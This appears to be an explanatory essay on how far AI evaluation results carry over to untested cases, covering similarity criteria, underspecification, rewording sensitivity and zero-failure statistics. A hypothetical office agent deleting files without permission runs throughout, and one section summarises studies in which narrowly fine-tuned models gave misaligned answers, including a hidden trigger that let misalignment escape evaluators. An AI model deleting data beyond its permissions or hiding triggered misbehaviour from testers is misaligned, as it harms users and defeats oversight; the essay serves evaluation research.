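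The best set of features is also hard to find when there are many to choose from. Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as the number of features grows.

An earlier version, *Second-Order Induction* (2018), contains a small example in which the records don't settle the matter. It has 12 cases, each with two yes-or-no features. Read as trials of an agent, they look like this:

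| Session | Permissions | Trials | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Narrow | 4 | 0 |
| Long | Narrow | 2 | 1 |
| Short | Wide | 2 | 1 |
| Long | Wide | 4 | 4 |

An evaluator who treats trials as similar when their sessions have the same length finds deletions in five of the six long sessions, and so predicts a deletion rate of 83 per cent for a new long session with narrow permissions. A colleague who groups trials by permissions finds deletions in one of the six with narrow permissions, and predicts 17 per cent. Predicting each trial from the others in its group gives an average squared error of 0.2 under either rule. Grouping by both features gives a prediction of 50 per cent for the new session, but the error rises to 0.33. This is because each group with mixed outcomes contains only two trials, one with a deletion and one without, so predicting either trial from the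 other gives the wrong answer.

Argenziano and Gilboa point out that if two features always occur together in the records, a rule based on either one will fit every recorded case equally well. The two rules can still give different predictions for the first case that has one feature without the other. Suppose every earlier agent had narrow permissions in copied folders and wide permissions on live databases. The records could not show whether the storage or the permissions caused any deletions, so they would not help a firm that planned to give its agent narrow permissions on a live database.

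Evaluators can learn even less about the weights from the office agent's spotless record, because every possible set of weights predicts it perfectly. Argenziano and Gilboa add a small penalty for each feature in use, to reflect the effort of collecting and remembering information. With this penalty, the best rule for 1,000 clean runs uses no features, so it treats live databases the same as copied folders. To learn which differences matter, evaluators need records with varied outcomes, such as failures by other agents or milder lapses by this one, like asking for permission too late. The encouraging result wouldn't cover live databases anyway, because it requires cases from the whole range and none of the 1,000 runs used a live database.

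Two evaluators with the same records may therefore disagree about whether a long Portuguese session is similar enough for them to accept claim (b), without either making an error. Readers need to know which differences each evaluator treated as minor, and on what evidence.

### Writing down both ends of the inference

Reynolds proposes a "projectibility audit" to expose these choices. Since rival descriptions can fit the same results, he asks evaluators to write down exactly what they are projecting from and to. Each record has five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The population must be defined by a rule for deciding which cases count, not by a broad label such as "office tasks". For claim (c), the records might read as follows.

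| Field | The 1,000 runs | Claim (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Current model with file tools | Current model with file and database tools |
| Population | Short English tasks drawn from a written rule | Whatever database tasks staff send |
| Conditions | Isolated copies, limited permissions | Live databases, wider permissions |
| Outcome | A file deleted without permission | A file or record deleted without permission |
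| Period | The week of the test | The next six months |

The claim mentions only the databases and the permissions, but the records show that the tools, the source of the tasks, the meaning of "deletion" and the period would also change. For each mismatch, the evaluator needs either evidence that it makes no difference or a narrower claim that removes it. For example, the firm could restrict (c) to short English tasks from a written rule, though this would also restrict what staff may ask the agent to do.

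The test report has to contain enough detail for such comparisons. Reynolds imagines 100 test items scored before and after some change. If half improve and half get worse, all by 0.2, the average stays the same, and a report that gives only the average will make the change seem minor. An evaluator with the individual scores could see that the change affected every item and check whether the items that got worse resemble the intended use.

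The audit doesn't show which differences matter. Reynolds says that judging this takes knowledge of the subject and of earlier failures, and that someone can fill in every field of the audit and still have a poor argument.

### When two sound results do not join

Evaluators often reach a distant case through a chain of inferences. Reynolds writes his principle that sound links may not make a sound chain as

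Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making C₁ and then C₂.

Sometimes neither of the two inferences covers a step that the application performs. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and in another study lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in memos from an application that looks up cases itself. Reynolds points out that the application might still overlook a decisive case in 20 per cent of its memos. Both results would be correct, because the model's test never required it to find cases and the lawyers were checking only the citations in front of them. Multiplying 90 per cent by 99 per cent would not reveal this serious defect.

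In other chains all five fields match and the prediction still fails. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the memo still has a defect after a lawyer's review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible values of D. One study can show how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, and another can show how often defects survive review. But the formula needs the survival rate *for systems with that score*. The average survival rate can stand in for it only if the score gives no further information about the review once the state of the draft is known.

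In a hypothetical example, a high-scoring system produces 20 defective drafts in 1,000, and a low-scoring system produces 180. Lawyers catch 180 of the 200 defects, or 90 per cent. If they caught 90 per cent of each system's defects, two would survive from the high scorer and 18 from the low scorer. But the high scorer mostly omits important cases, while the low scorer mostly invents citations, which are easier to spot. The lawyers therefore catch only 4 of the high scorer's defects but 176 of the low scorer's. That leaves 16 from the high scorer and 4 from the low scorer, so the system with the better benchmark score produces more defective memos after review.

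Reynolds works through a full audit for an imaginary group of employment lawyers in Ontario. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model, and the lawyers are considering an application built on that model that searches their legal database and drafts one-page memos. They want to use it for requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and requests about how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. They freeze the application and its settings, then test it on 200 later requests of each kind. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the cases that each memo must cite. In a second condition, the researchers add irrelevant cases on the same topic to the search results.

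A defect is a citation that leads nowhere, a cited passage that doesn't support the memo's statement, or a missing case from the list. The lawyers decide in advance that a claim is supported if they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of reviewed memos have defects, and no citation that leads nowhere survives the review. The claim is defeated if they can be equally confident that the rate is above 3 per cent, or if such a citation survives. Otherwise, it is unresolved. Reynolds made up the results to illustrate the rule.

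| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95% limit on the final rate | Bad citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
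| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

Both kinds of request belong to employment law and use the same application and database. Their drafts are also fairly similar, with defects in 19 and 26 per cent under ordinary conditions. But the review removes 37 of 38 defects in one case and only 34 of 52 in the other. Someone who judged similarity by the subject or the drafts would have approved a use that fails the firm's standard. Whether a later version of the application would be similar enough is also unresolved, because nobody tested one.

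The study does not show whether the developer's benchmark score predicts good memos, because the lawyers tested only one application with one score. They would need to test several systems with different scores to find a relationship. Reynolds says that such direct evidence replaces the inference from the benchmark instead of completing it. A test of the office agent on a realistic copy of a live database would likewise replace the inference from the 1,000 folder runs.

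### Testing a criterion

Evaluators who are free to adjust a similarity criterion can use it to defend a bad claim. After a failure in Portuguese, they might decide that language had been a major difference all along and narrow the claim to exclude the failure. Reynolds acknowledges this risk and recommends writing down the claim, and what results would refute it, before the final test. If evaluators also fix the similarity criterion then, they can test it by using the results of one evaluation to predict the results of another.

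In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan describes a procedure called a prediction evaluation. In his example, a developer seeking a regulator's approval for a model submits the model's test results. The regulator builds a second set of tests, perhaps with more varied inputs or different tools, and describes them to the developer in detail. Under supervision, and without running the new tests, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator then compares the predictions with what the model does. A developer who does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how the first results generalise, so the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or delay the release.

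Evaluators could compare the two criteria from the four-trial example in this way. For a Portuguese session with a database tool, the criterion that treats language as minor predicted a failure rate of 75 per cent, and the one that treats tool access as minor predicted 4 per cent. Suppose that evaluators run 20 such sessions in a safe copy and 14 end in a deletion. Counting a deletion as 1 and a clean session as 0, the average squared error is 0.21 for the first criterion and 0.65 for the second. Predicting 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, much better than the second criterion, so the evaluators have a reason to stop treating tool access as a minor difference.

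Scoring is harder when failures are rare. If the agent deletes something in one task in 1,000, a developer who always answers "no deletion" will be right 99.9 per cent of the time without understanding anything. Zhou and colleagues make a related point that average accuracy doesn't help predict which questions a model will get right. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. When failures are rare, the control group could also answer "no deletion" every time, so the developer would have to do better than that to show any understanding.

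The direction of an error also matters, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. But if the regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the prediction itself, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

He also raises an objection to his own proposal: the developer could run the second set of tests without predicting anything, and might reasonably trust the model if it passed. That trust would be reasonable for the conditions in the second set, which become part of the tested range with or without predictions. The predictions matter for conditions that remain untested after both sets, because only the predictions test the criterion evaluators would use there. Even then, a criterion that correctly predicts the effect of a new language hasn't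 been tested on live databases, so the second set has to vary the features on which the eventual claim depends.

Some researchers already score forecasts of this kind. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from a few of its results and the records of older models. For eight models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the typical error was 6.0 to 12.4 points with one score from the new model and 0.5 to 3.7 points with ten. Claim (d) is testable in this respect because a firm can check how well its older agents' records predict each new version. But the method needs some results from the new version, and it predicts scores on benchmarks that have been run on older models.

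*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method meant to resemble actual use more closely. Developers take the openings of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. They can then publish the rates of misbehaviour they expect and compare them with the rates users encounter after release. The paper calls tool use the hardest setting, because a faithful simulation may have to reconstruct outside systems that change as the agent works. For claim (c), that means reconstructing the database as it stood at each request, including any records the agent had already altered.

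## Do learned systems behave alike in similar cases?

Evaluators can decide in advance which cases count as similar and still be wrong, because a system may respond differently to cases that everyone considers alike. To a person, "tidy the March folder" and "clean up the files from March" are the same request, but only experiments can show whether the office agent handles them the same way. In experiments of this kind, researchers have rebuilt tests using the original procedure, retrained models with a different random seed, reworded questions, and trained models on one narrow task to see how their behaviour changed on others.

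### The same recipe, new photographs

Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on a rebuilt ImageNet test that was meant to differ as little as possible from the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They asked online workers to pick out the correctly labelled ones, using instructions close to the original ones. The best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent. The new test had 10,000 photographs, so chance could explain only about one point of that fall. On CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images that they rebuilt in a similar way, models lost between 3 and 15 points.

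Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7. The order of the models hardly changed. These results are evidence against overfitting, which was a plausible concern because developers had tuned their models to the old tests for years. Overfitting should have made the improvements smaller on the new tests.

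Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives, though they don't claim it is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of classifying an image correctly is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy on the whole test is

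Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

When σ is 1 and μ is 0, a classifier with a skill of 1.5 scores 86 per cent and one with a skill of 1 scores 76 per cent. If μ rises to 0.5, their scores fall to 76 and 64 per cent, so the better classifier stays ahead and loses 10 points, compared with 12 for the other.

Under this model, evaluators could predict the new scores if they knew how much harder the new images were. Recht and colleagues used the share of workers who accepted an image's label as a guide to difficulty, and built three tests from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the test with the most widely accepted images, 3.2 points lower on the test of images that at least 70 per cent of workers had accepted, and 11.8 points lower on the test matched to the original's acceptance rates.

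Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a fault in the matching. If someone flips each coin ten times to find coins that always land heads, about one fair coin in 1,024 will pass by luck. Flickr had many doubtful pictures, and only about ten workers had judged each one, so a Flickr picture with a high acceptance rate was more likely to have got it by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same rate. When 40 workers judged each image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2 per cent for the original test and 80.7 per cent for the rebuilt one. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop.

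The correction supports moderate agnosticism, because much of the drop came from mistakenly judging the two sets of images to be equally difficult. It also shows that following the same procedure doesn't guarantee similar cases. The office agent's evaluators avoid this problem for claim (a) by drawing task 1,001 with the same program as the others. Another firm that wrote its own task rule from a description of theirs would still face the problem.

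Evaluators also cannot assume that a model that outperforms another on familiar data will do so on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes classifiers trained on handwritten digits whose colour often indicated the right label. Some of the training labels were deliberately wrong. Once the classifiers had memorised these wrong labels, higher accuracy on familiar data no longer went with higher accuracy on data where colour was less helpful, although it did when training stopped earlier.

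### Equal scores, different models

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its parameters' starting values and the order of its examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, digitally altered versions, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

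| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

All 50 classifiers did worse on the altered images, which a general difficulty scale could explain. But their scores also varied far more than on the unaltered images, and a classifier's ordinary score was little help in predicting how well it would do on pixelated or blurred ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

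In the earlier example, every protected file had "final" in its name, so either the name or the permission would predict the correct behaviour. One training run might produce an agent that checks permissions and the next an agent that checks names, and both would pass all 1,000 tasks. This problem differs from misleading training data, which would give every copy the same defect.

The medical cases are closer to real deployment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random start of the final training stage. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The predicted risks of two versions matched actual disease rates almost equally well for the four familiar camera types, but one version's matched worse than the other's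 for the fifth.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in a speech recogniser built on a language model. They started six training runs from identical parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. On recordings like those in the training data, the six error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a more varied public collection, they spanned 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. Among Black speakers, whom the system served least well, error rates differed by 4.68 points across the seeds, while the usual margin of error for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Larger and more varied training data reduced these differences but did not remove them. Training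 for longer on the same data did not reduce them.

Other studies have found more stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next word or word fragment. Only the larger models grew more alike again late in training, and agreement was more reliable for common words than for rare ones. Agreement may also be less reliable for rare actions, such as an unauthorised deletion, but evaluators cannot infer that from word probabilities alone.

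Underspecification gives evaluators a reason to suspend judgement on claim (d), because a retrained agent could match the old one's score and still behave differently outside the tested range. It doesn't undermine claim (a), which concerns one stored copy. For (b) and (c), someone who holds the mechanism view needs evidence about this particular agent as well as about how developers trained it.

### Rewording the question

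A stored model can also respond inconsistently. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the originals and the paraphrases to 34 models. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. But the models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

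In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. They had one language model write about 20 variations of each problem and another check that the correct answer had not changed. Phi-4, a small open model, got 93.4 per cent of the original school mathematics problems right. It got 99.2 per cent right in at least one wording, but only 38.2 per cent right in every wording. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the average gap between the last two measures was 74.7 percentage points.

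Requiring a correct answer on every version is very demanding, so that gap doesn't mean an ordinary user would see accuracy fall to 38 per cent. If each of 20 rewordings independently had a 5 per cent chance of spoiling a correct answer, only 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, of correct answers would stay correct across all 20. But the rates for single rewordings were often higher than 5 per cent. Across all the models, splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions spoiled 48.9 per cent of correct answers, and adding white space spoiled 11.7 per cent. On a problem about the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 answered correctly when the request was more polite, but replied that it had too little information when the problem was split into a series of questions.

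Rewording a problem could make models answer it wrongly even when they had been confident. It did so for 18.5 per cent of the correct original answers that had an average word probability of at least 0.95. Thakur and colleagues removed random variation between runs by always taking the most probable next word. However, they had not compared the automatic checks with human judgements, so some rewordings may have changed the problem, and some answers may have been marked incorrectly.

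*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring rules that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Scores and rankings varied much less across wordings when a language model marked the answers. This finding weakens the evidence from studies that rely on such rules, but it can't explain all the results of Thakur and colleagues, who used a language model to mark answers.

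Results for more capable models vary with the type of change. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's performance fell by an average of 0.38 to 6.49 per cent across six multiple-choice benchmarks, depending on the type of alteration. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in its reasoning mode, on samples of 100 questions. The drop was smaller in its standard mode, although both modes were about equally accurate on clean text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) arranges changes by severity. Through the first four levels, the four models tested declined gradually and their ranking stayed the same. At the fifth, where the premise of the question becomes impossible, o4-mini's accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 98 per cent on unaltered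 questions.

Changing the data in a problem is a different test, because the correct answer may change too. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the results of running 684 short programs with 99.12 per cent accuracy. It did much worse when the same programs had new inputs, with a change of −19.52 on the paper's robustness measure. Four other models did better on the new inputs. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the original items therefore didn't show that it could follow the programs reliably.

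These studies are evidence against any version of moderate agnosticism that assumes inputs with the same meaning will produce the same behaviour. They give less support to strong agnosticism, because the effects of rewording are measurable and partly predictable. Thakur and colleagues ranked 32 types of rewording by how many correct answers each one turned wrong, and the rankings for different models had an average correlation of 0.77. Evaluators could use such results to decide which differences in wording their criterion should treat as major.

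### What people expect a model to get right

People nevertheless extend trust from one case to another based on which cases seem related to them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how seeing an answer to one question changed people's expectations about another. These expectations were regular enough for language-processing models to predict them.

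The researchers then compared the expectations with what language models got right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. People see a very capable model's good answers, trust it, and then use it for questions that seem related but that it gets wrong. A weaker model's visible mistakes may stop them from using it before they reach those questions. Better average performance can therefore lead people to make worse choices about where to use a model.

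In a small check on human performance, Recht and colleagues found that people's average accuracy on the images hardest for models did not differ significantly between the original and new CIFAR-10 sets. Someone relying on their own experience would have called the old and new images equally easy. Similarly, the later rewording study found that giving a problem a new persona or reordering its paragraphs, which leaves every number and relation in place, turned more correct answers into wrong ones than replacing the things it mentions.

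*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) suggests why cases that seem similar to people may not be similar for a learned system. People apply common sense and causal knowledge to a new case, while statistical systems mainly use correlations in their training data. This is a perspective paper that reports no experiment and generalises broadly about both people and machines. Its more useful point for evaluation is that people and machines can work together if the machine's *results* fit human concepts, even if it reaches them differently. For the office agent, evaluators would have to show that its behaviour changes where a colleague would expect it to, such as when permission is missing, and stays the same where a colleague would see no difference.

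### Narrow training with remote effects

Models can treat similar cases differently, but training on one kind of case can also change their behaviour in cases that people consider unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model eight selected open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

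In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so further coding practice was not the cause. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the flawed code, not on the code alone. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the trained model gave misaligned answers to the same open questions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With the trigger, it gave them more often than the model trained without one. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could have run hundreds of tests and found no misalignment, even if the model could not detect that it was being tested.

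Later work reproduced the effect with other kinds of training data, including bad medical advice, and in much smaller models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for an explanation by comparing the models' internal activity before and after the narrow training. It found several patterns associated with misaligned characters. Strengthening one of these, which the paper calls a "toxic persona" feature, led to more misaligned answers, and weakening it led to fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

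On this explanation, insecure code and contempt for humans are connected because a similar kind of character might produce both. That supports the mechanism view, since visible similarities alone would not have linked them. But the researchers found the feature after seeing the behaviour. To justify a claim about an untested case with it, evaluators would first need to use it to predict correctly how new training affects behaviour unlike what was trained.

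For the office agent, the result is most relevant to claim (d). Under a loose similarity criterion, evaluators might count a new version with one small correction as similar enough to the version they tested. But if the correction involved training the agent on a few thousand examples of faster file handling, and some of those examples skipped a permission check, the agent's behaviour might also change on tasks that don't involve files. Evaluators can't judge how much behaviour has changed by how narrow the training seems, so they need to test the new version on tasks the correction wasn't meant to affect.

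### Averages and single cases

Accuracy scores can be nearly equal even when the individual answers differ. In the paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues, average accuracy across all the models was 54 per cent on both the first and fifth paraphrases, even though individual models often changed their answers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that were almost as accurate as one another on both ImageNet and ObjectNet. Yet any two of them disagreed, on average, on about 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

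*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates the extreme case with two versions of a model that both score 60 per cent but give the same prediction on only 20 per cent of items. This is the smallest possible overlap, because two models with that accuracy must both be right on at least 20 items in every 100. A user who knew only that both versions score 60 per cent would know almost nothing about whether the second will answer a particular question as the first did.

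Suppose the office agent attempts the same 1,000 tasks in two wordings and deletes a file without permission on five tasks in each wording. The rate is 0.5 per cent both times, but the five tasks might be completely different. A firm could still use the rate to decide how many backups to keep. But a clerk who rewords a request that succeeded yesterday could not take that success as proof that the new wording will work today. Nor could the clerk's manager conclude that a fault was gone because a failed task succeeded when reworded.

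*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a related argument about predicting people's behaviour. A hiring model's accuracy across many applicants can legitimately inform a forecast about one of them. But an applicant may match the records on every measured feature and differ in something nobody recorded, so an employer needs further grounds to judge that person. Likewise, an untested task can match earlier ones on every feature in the evaluators' criterion but differ in a phrase that changes what the agent does.

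Averages carry over more reliably, but only while the mix of cases stays roughly the same. If staff usually split their requests into smaller questions and no test task was split this way, the test average could be wrong for the whole office. The evaluators can reduce this risk by adding real staff wordings to the rule that generates the tasks.

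## How many tests a claim about similar cases needs

Suppose for now that the firm never changes the office agent and gives it only tasks generated by the same rule as its 1,000 test tasks. The mix of cases is then the same in testing and in use, and what the evaluators can say about the deletion rate depends on how many test runs they have.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the share of all such tasks that end in an unauthorised deletion. A task drawn at random ends well with probability 1 − p, so n independent tasks all end well with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest deletion rate that a clean record leaves plausible, evaluators pick a small probability, usually 5 per cent, and solve

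(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 clean tasks, the limit is 0.3 per cent. At any higher rate, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would come out clean. This is what statisticians mean by 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent.

A rate of 0.3 per cent would produce about 30,000 deletions in 10 million tasks. The evaluators would need about 3 million clean runs to claim with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

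*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits this bound to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Engineers use similar calculations to plan what *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls demonstrator experiments, which include enough runs to certify a given reliability if none fails. Modest claims need few runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies in simulation, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to put the failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* also cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula requires 22, so the smaller number presumably relies on further knowledge of how the product fails.

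The number of test runs needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, which makes testing alone impractical for ultra-reliable software, such as a program that keeps an aircraft in the air. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, assuming the chance of failure is the same in every hour. That is more than 340,000 years on one computer, or more than 340 years on a thousand. If they changed the program during testing, they would have to start again or argue that the earlier results still applied.

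A clean record is also weak evidence that an equally long run of future tasks will be clean. Suppose an evaluator begins by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 clean tasks, the probability of a deletion at task 1,001 is 1 in 1,002, but the probability that the next 1,000 tasks will all be clean is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. An evaluator who already had good reason to expect a careful agent could be more optimistic, but some of that optimism would come from the earlier reason and not from the test.

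A test that finds one failure is still useful. A single deletion in 1,000 tasks raises the 95 per cent upper limit on the deletion rate from 0.3 to about 0.47 per cent. Hiding failures is much worse than reporting them. If the true rate is 0.3 per cent, a firm that keeps running batches of 1,000 tasks until one has no deletions has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Evaluators can also mislead themselves by checking as they go and stopping when the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* offers a limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often developers check it.

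All these figures hold only if someone notices every failure. If the evaluators' checks catch only half of all deletions, 1,000 runs with no detected deletions support a limit of 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* allows for missed failures in a search for new kinds of misbehaviour among about 700,000 conversations. It assumes that there are at most ten new kinds to find, and that reviewers will recognise a new kind if it appears at least ten times. On those assumptions, the search can rule out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, whereas the simple 3/n rule would give a limit of once in 233,000.

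### What current test sets can show

A large enough sample is the first of the three requirements in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. To make it precise, the paper calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two harm rates, p and half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

The office agent's 1,000 runs reduce the odds of a 1 per cent deletion rate against a 0.5 per cent rate by a factor of about 150. They reduce the odds of a rate of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 only to 0.61 of what they were, so someone who had thought these two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 38 per cent.

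The table shows how many clean, independent prompts evaluators need at four harm rates.

| Purpose of the test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chance of a clean result at this rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of this rate tenfold, against half the rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

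The paper compares these requirements with eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for a tenfold shift at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on it 59.4 per cent of the time. Comparing two models takes more data. Evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent. With the eight existing sets, that chance ranged from 14.9 to 59.3 per cent.

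These calculations assume the harm rates and use only the size of each set, so they don't rank the sets by quality. One of the eight sets contains safe prompts and measures how often a model refuses them unnecessarily. Still, the paper makes a good case that current test sets can support claims about common harms but are far too small for very rare ones. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, they cannot halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1 in 70,000, even if no prompt produces a harmful response. In such cases, the paper recommends that evaluators look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

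The number of prompts may also overstate the number of independent tests. If prompts come in groups of m similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose another firm wrote 40 task templates and filled in each one 25 times, with a correlation of 0.1. Its 1,000 runs would be worth roughly 294 independent ones, and a clean record would support a limit of about 1 per cent for tasks in general. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 has a similar problem. It reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users. The paper's preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers found exact counts of both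 failures and trials for only one measurement.

Evaluators can sometimes replace a large number of runs with a test that better distinguishes careless agents from careful ones. Suppose that a team of experts who try to provoke an unauthorised deletion succeed with 90 per cent of careless agents and 10 per cent of careful ones. If they fail with the office agent, the odds that it is careless fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much. But if the experts also succeeded with 85 per cent of careful agents, their failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the experts succeed with careful agents as well as careless ones. A campaign of 100 attempts counts as one trial when each attempt builds on the last. The result shows whether the agent is careless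 under attack, but not how often it makes unauthorised deletions in ordinary work.

### Forecasting failures that no test produced

The zero-failure bound uses one yes-or-no result from each task. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test input by estimating the probability that it produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that the model refuses in one test might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and such small probabilities add up across millions of requests.

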